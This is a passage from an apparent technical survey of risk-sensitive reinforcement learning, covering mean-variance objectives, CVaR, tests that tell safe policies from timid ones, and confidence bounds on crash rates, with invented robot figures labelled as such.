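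Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that a random policy can do better than any fixed one. Suppose the variance may not exceed 0.5, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble whose reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Always gambling would break the limit, so the best fixed policy earns 0. Gambling 29% of the time stays within the limit and earns 0.29 on average.

### Giving up a free point

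Mean-variance optimisation can favour strange policies, such as turning down reward to make the return less variable. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability and then chooses whether to take another point. If it takes the point only after receiving 0, its return is always 1, whereas if it always takes the point, its return is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25.

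With λ = 3, the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent turns down an available point after a good start. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

### Algorithms that find good approximations

When rewards are not whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis round them to a fine grid and approximate the best trade-offs between mean and variance. The running time grows with the size of the rewards and the accuracy required.

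Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, offer a more direct method. They replace the unknown mean in the variance with a trial value m and maximise

E[G] − λE[(G − m)²]

For a fixed m, this is an ordinary problem whose state includes the running total. The algorithm solves it, sets m to the average return of the resulting policy, and repeats. It stops after finitely many rounds, but it may stop at a local optimum.

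The free-point game shows how. Starting from m = 1.5 with λ = 3, the best policy is always to take the point. Its average return is 1.5, so m doesn't change and the algorithm stops at a score of 0.75. Starting from m = 1, it finds the policy that scores 1. (Here the failure does no harm, since the policy with the lower score never earns less and often earns more.)

Xia and Yu prove that their algorithm finds the global optimum under an extra condition, which the classic multi-period investment problem satisfies. In their experiments, it always found the global optimum for investment and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management. So the hardness result doesn't rule out mean-variance planning in practice, and a better reason to avoid it is that it can favor policies that throw away reward.

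### The criteria compared

This table's last column compares worst-case data needs with those of a risk-neutral agent. "Memory" means information about past rewards, and "efficient" assumes a table of manageable size.

| Criterion | Exact planning | Needs memory? | Extra state | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Efficient | No | None | Baseline |
| Worst case | Efficient | No | None | Enough to see every decisive outcome |
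| Static entropic risk | Efficient | No | Time step, if rewards are discounted | About eˣ/x² times as much for large x = βG_max |
| Nested entropic risk | Efficient | No | None | Grows as e^(β/(1−γ)) |
| Static CVaR | Efficient if the running total has few possible values; otherwise needs a grid | Yes | Running total or remaining shortfall | About 1/α times as much |
| Nested CVaR | Efficient | No | None | Up to about 1/α^(H+1) times as much; less if no reachable state is very rare |
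| Average minus variance | NP-hard in general; manageable if the running total has few possible values | Yes | Running total | No comparable general bound |

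## Testing whether the trained policy is safe or merely timid

An agent trained with a cautious objective may still cause disasters, or it may avoid them by giving up far more reward than necessary. Crash records alone aren't enough to tell whether an agent has good judgement or is merely timid, because a robot that stays at its charging station also never crashes. A useful test measures both average and tail returns, and compares the agent with others trained with more and less caution.

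### Comparing policies on fresh episodes

1. Choose one tail measure for the test, such as CVaR at α = 0.05, before seeing any results.
2. Train a risk-neutral agent and agents at several risk levels, each with several random seeds. Add a policy that does nothing.
3. Freeze the policies and run each one on episodes that played no part in training.
4. Plot average return against tail return, and look for the level beyond which the average keeps falling but the tail stops improving.
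5. Test the chosen policy again on new episodes, because the best of several results usually owes something to luck.

In the invented figures below, each policy controls a delivery robot for 2,000 fresh episodes. A crash returns −100, and for simplicity, all crash-free trips under a given policy have the same return.

| Trained at α | Crashes | Return without a crash | Average return | CVaR at 0.05 |
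|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 60 | 75 | 69.8 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 70 | 68.3 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 66 | 65.7 | 59.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 60 | 59.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50 | 49.9 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from risk-neutral training to α = 0.5 lowers the average return by 1.5 points and improves the tail by 66. Lowering α to 0.2 reduces the average by another 2.6 points and improves the tail by 23. Below 0.2 the average keeps falling and the tail doesn't improve, so 0.2 is the best choice. At 0.01 the robot never leaves its base, so a designer who counted only crashes would pick that policy.

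The table also shows that the policy trained at 0.2 has a better CVaR at 0.05 than the policy trained at 0.05. The gap is 12 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. The policy trained at 0.05 should have scored best on that measure, so its training fell short, probably because the agent had too few tail episodes to learn from. A better algorithm might therefore move the point at which extra caution stops helping.

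The ranking also depends on the CVaR level used for testing. At 0.01, the policy trained at 0.1 would come first, with 44 against 33 for the one trained at 0.2. A designer who picks the measure after seeing the results can make any of several policies look best.

Yang and colleagues published a real comparison of this kind for their Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. A simulated robot had to reach a goal while keeping its safety cost below 15. They ran each type of agent 300 times, 100 for each of three seeds:

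| Training | Average return | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on cost | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Limit on average cost | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| Limit on CVaR, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

The agent with a limit on average cost stayed within it, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of runs, and it did worse than the agent trained at α = 0.9 in every column. Among the CVaR agents, tail cost was still falling at α = 0.1, so the lower return did come with some added safety. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.5 cut the tail cost by 13.5 and the return by 0.37 points, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the tail cost by only 3.6 and the return by a further 0.62 points. These tail figures are imprecise because the worst tenth contains only 30 runs.

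Caution does not always lower the average return. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) found that policies trained with a risk measure frequently beat risk-neutral ones, apparently because caution offset errors in the approximate value function. If a cautious agent has the higher average in a test, the risk-neutral baseline has not reached its optimum, and the comparison understates how much caution lowers the average.

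### Confidence bounds on the tail

The policy trained at 0.2 has an estimated CVaR of 59.4, but that figure rests on four crashes. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds that allow for the luck of the sample. In terms of returns, the lower bound works as follows:

1. Calculate ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ), where n is the number of episodes and 1 − δ is the confidence, with δ no greater than 0.5. For 2,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 2.74%. With that confidence, the true chance of a return at or below any given value is at most ε above the observed share.
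2. Assume the worst by moving a probability of ε from the highest returns to the lowest possible return, here −100.
3. Recalculate CVaR. The worst 5% now consists of 2.94% crashes and 2.06% successful trips, which gives about −31.5.

This is far below the estimate of 59.4. With 100,000 episodes and the same share of crashes, the bound would be about 46.

The lowest possible return strongly affects the bound. If a crash could return −1,000, the bound would fall to about −524 even though no such crash had occurred. The original paper got this wrong, and Thomas (2020) corrected it in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, where the pessimistic bound depends on the worst possible value, not the best. When returns have no lowest value, a bound needs another assumption. For heavy-tailed returns, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on their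 moments (averages of powers of the return) and truncates extreme values.

Stronger assumptions or sharper mathematics can narrow the gap. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound whose main error term shrinks as 1/√(αn), for quantities with a known range. Another option is to bound only the crash rate. As *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) notes, a finished policy is a fixed function, so the number of test episodes that exceed a safety budget follows a binomial distribution. Four crashes in 2,000 trips support a crash rate of at most 0.46% with 95% confidence. For the invented robot, the three methods give:

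| Method | Assumption about returns | Lower bound on CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | Never below −100 | −31.5 |
| *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* | Between −100 and 100 | 4 |
| Binomial bound on crashes | Always exactly 66 or −100 | 51 |

The binomial bound is the tightest because it assumes the size of every loss is known. If costs vary, their sizes need a bound too, and *Certified Safety Curation* warns that this takes more episodes. With only 100 episodes in its setting, the range of possible costs dominates the result, however low the observed costs are.

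Each of these bounds holds for one policy. If a designer calculates a 95% bound for each of six policies, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 30%. Using 99.2% confidence for each keeps that chance below 5%.

The strength of a perfect safety record also depends on how many episodes it covers. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. At 95% confidence, the shorter record supports a success rate of at least 74%, and the longer one at least 98.5%. In general, n episodes without a disaster support a disaster rate below about 3/n at that confidence level, so showing that a robot crashes less than once in a million trips takes about three million trips without a crash. A test of 2,000 trips would miss a one-in-10,000 disaster 82% of the time. Testers can oversample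 known dangers, as CeSoR does in training, but they can't oversample dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Signs of over-conservatism

An agent may look timid because its objective favours timid behaviour, or because training failed to find a better policy. Comparing the agent with a simple hand-written policy can often show which. If the hand-written policy scores higher on the agent's training objective, training has failed. If it scores lower but people still prefer it, the fault lies in the risk measure, the risk level or the reward.

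| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to act | Disaster is possible on every route, as in Gaskett's cliff world; or training stalled | Score a competent hand-written policy on the training objective |
| Takes long detours | The short route is dangerous; or the objective exaggerates small risks, as nested CVaR can | Run both routes many times and compare their static CVaR |
| Never explores | It overestimates the cost of places it has rarely visited | Keep the objective and change only the exploration |
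| Behaves identically at every level | One policy is best at every level; training contained no disasters; or the risk level has no effect on the policy | Count the disasters in training, then try a small task whose best route is known to change with α |

Taking a detour does not by itself show that an agent is too cautious. In the cliff task of *Beyond Expectations* (2024), the agent sometimes moves in a random direction, so the shortest route makes a fall more likely. The paper's risk-averse agent fell less often than one trained with an ordinary policy gradient.

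Poor exploration is harder to recognise because it looks like excessive caution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of the guarded maze. The short route has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always has a cost of 4. The agent had to keep its CVaR cost at α = 0.05 below 5, so the long route was correct. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic learned to take it in 60% of runs when a guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% of runs when a guard appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs, it could get stuck taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route.

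Their method, ORAC, kept the same objective but explored more optimistically. It trains several networks to predict rewards and costs, and where they disagree, it assumes a higher reward and a lower cost. Success rates rose to 100% and 80%. Since the objective had not changed, the older agent failed because of how it explored, not because of the risk level.

ORAC also did better at managing a simulated building's energy during power cuts, where the cost limit was 720:

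| Agent | Average return | Average cost | CVaR of cost at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

Both cautious agents stayed within the limit even in the tail. The older agent was over-conservative, giving up another 119 points of return for a tail cost only 3 points lower.

### A portfolio that almost never took a risk

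The choice of measure can also make an agent timid. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) trained an agent to divide money between a liquid asset and a risky one. The liquid asset paid a fixed interest rate, and the agent could sell it at any time. The risky asset's rate switched at random between high and low, the agent could not sell it until it matured, and it sometimes defaulted. All the money started in the liquid asset. At each step the agent either moved a fixed fraction into the risky asset or did nothing, and its reward was the logarithm of the investment return.

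They compared three objectives:

- Maximising the average return produced a risky policy with the higher gain.
- Maximising the average return with a variance of at most 20 produced a more moderate policy with a lower gain.
- Maximising the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, produced a policy that almost never bought the risky asset.

Tamar and colleagues plotted the distributions of returns but didn't list the averages, so it is unclear how much average return was sacrificed. They called the third result interesting and suggested other risk measures might be more prudent. García and Fernández likewise take that result as a reason to avoid the Sharpe ratio.

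Much of this result comes from the formula, which divides the average return by its standard deviation. Suppose that holding almost only the liquid asset earns 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a mixed portfolio earns 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The ratios are 10 and 5, so the agent hardly invests. With no randomness at all, the liquid asset's ratio would be infinite, and Tamar and colleagues had to make the policy slightly random to keep the variance above zero. Investors usually subtract the return on a safe asset before dividing. Subtracting 1 here would change the ratios to 0 and 4, and the agent would choose the mixed portfolio. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the ratio than against the usual one.

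Poor optimisation may also have caused some of the loss in return that seemed to come from limiting variance. In a later test on the same kind of portfolio, *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018) found that the 2012 method had the lowest average return of those compared, while a new algorithm earned more with less variance.

### Harm during learning

A policy can pass every test above after crashing thousands of times in training, because a cautious objective can't protect an agent from a danger it has never encountered. A cautious objective can still reduce the harm. Yang and colleagues found that agents with a lower α broke the safety limit less often during training.

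Demonstrations can supply some of the missing knowledge. García and Fernández describe the winner of a 2009 helicopter-hovering competition, which started with neural networks that copied error-free teachers and allowed only slight changes to those networks. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues instead recorded a teacher's flights, learned a model of the helicopter from them, and used the model to compute a policy before flying the helicopter with it. Such a learner can outperform its teacher. But demonstrations never cover every state, and an agent that explores beyond them doesn't know the dangers there.

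A teacher who stays available can help in unfamiliar states if the agent asks at the right time. One early rule was to ask when all actions had similar estimated values. This works badly in mazes, where most actions do have similar values because one wrong step is easy to undo. García and Fernández's method asks when the current state is too far from every known state. With a fixed distance, help could come too late, so a later version makes the agent gradually more likely to follow the teacher as it approaches unfamiliar states.

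Crashes in a simulator harm nobody, but the real world may be more dangerous than the simulator. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds to samples from a different distribution, provided there is a known limit on how far the two distributions differ. A small difference can change CVaR a lot. If the invented robot crashed 1 percentage point more often in reality than in the simulator, its CVaR at 0.05 would be 33 points lower.

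Constraints on exploration can block dangerous actions before the agent tries them. One approach permits only actions from which the agent can return to its starting state with a chosen probability. That would rule out crashing a helicopter, because a crashed helicopter can't recover on its own. McCarthy and colleagues point out that methods that interrupt or block unsafe actions rely on strict assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment or a known safe policy, and can make exploration too cautious.

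### Limits on harm compared with weights on risk

Constraints can also replace the risk-sensitive objective. A constrained agent maximises its average return while keeping some measure of harm within a limit, whereas a risk-weighted agent trades return against risk at a fixed rate.

A limit is easier to state and check than a weight. A regulator can require that fewer than 1% of trips end in a collision, and a tester can count the collisions. The designer doesn't have to decide how much delivery speed would justify an injury. A weight is more natural when gains and losses are both in money, and it still ranks the available policies when none of them meets the limit. It also keeps rewarding extra safety, while a constrained agent has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. In Yang and colleagues' test, the agents with mild limits still cut through hazardous areas to earn more reward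 while staying within those limits.

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) write in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* that a designer can subtract a weighted risk measure instead of setting a limit on risk "without loss of generality". That claim is too strong for a single learned policy. A policy can earn more than any other within the limit and still not be the best at any weight, as the example of the fast, medium and slow policies in "Writing the caution into the reward signal" showed.

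García and Fernández make three criticisms of constrained methods:

- The right threshold is hard to choose, and a poor one is either too permissive or too restrictive.
- The methods don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.
- They define risk through the return or its variance, which doesn't suit most dangerous tasks.

Choosing α or β is just as hard as choosing a threshold, and a limit on collisions is at least easier to discuss. Short-term harm is also a problem for most risk-weighted methods. The objection to return and variance was fair in 2015, but it doesn't apply to a limit on a separate measure of harm. Where people can agree on such a measure and a limit, a constraint seems the better choice, as long as it applies to the tail and not only to the average.

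### What a successful test supports

Suppose the robot trained at α = 0.2 crashes four times again in a second set of 2,000 trips. Its designers could then claim, with 95% confidence, that this policy crashes on at most 0.46% of trips like those in the second test. The claim doesn't depend on how they trained the robot. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise takes the policy as given, and certifies how likely it is to reach a chosen level of performance on a new task. A mistaken probability or a poor algorithm in training therefore doesn't invalidate the result. The claim does need these assumptions:

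- **Policy:** the robot stops learning after the test, and nobody changes its software.
- **Conditions:** the test trips are independent and come from the same distribution as the trips in use.
- **Model:** if the test ran in a simulator, the simulator produces crashes at least as often as reality does.
- **Reward:** for any claim about returns, the reward reflects the harms people care about, and the lowest possible return is known.

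Operating conditions are the easiest part of a test to get wrong. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose strategies work in an office but are dangerous on a factory floor. *CORE-RL* (2026) therefore ties its performance certificates to a stated range of operating conditions and uses 10,000 test runs for each combination of policy and disturbance. The certificates bound only average performance, so a claim about the tail would need a separate bound.

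A test scored only by returns can't reveal harms that the reward leaves out. Testers should also record collisions, near misses and damage directly, along with how often the agent completes its task. Even then, the results can show that a policy is more timid than the alternatives tested, but they can't rule out that an untested, bolder policy would be just as safe.
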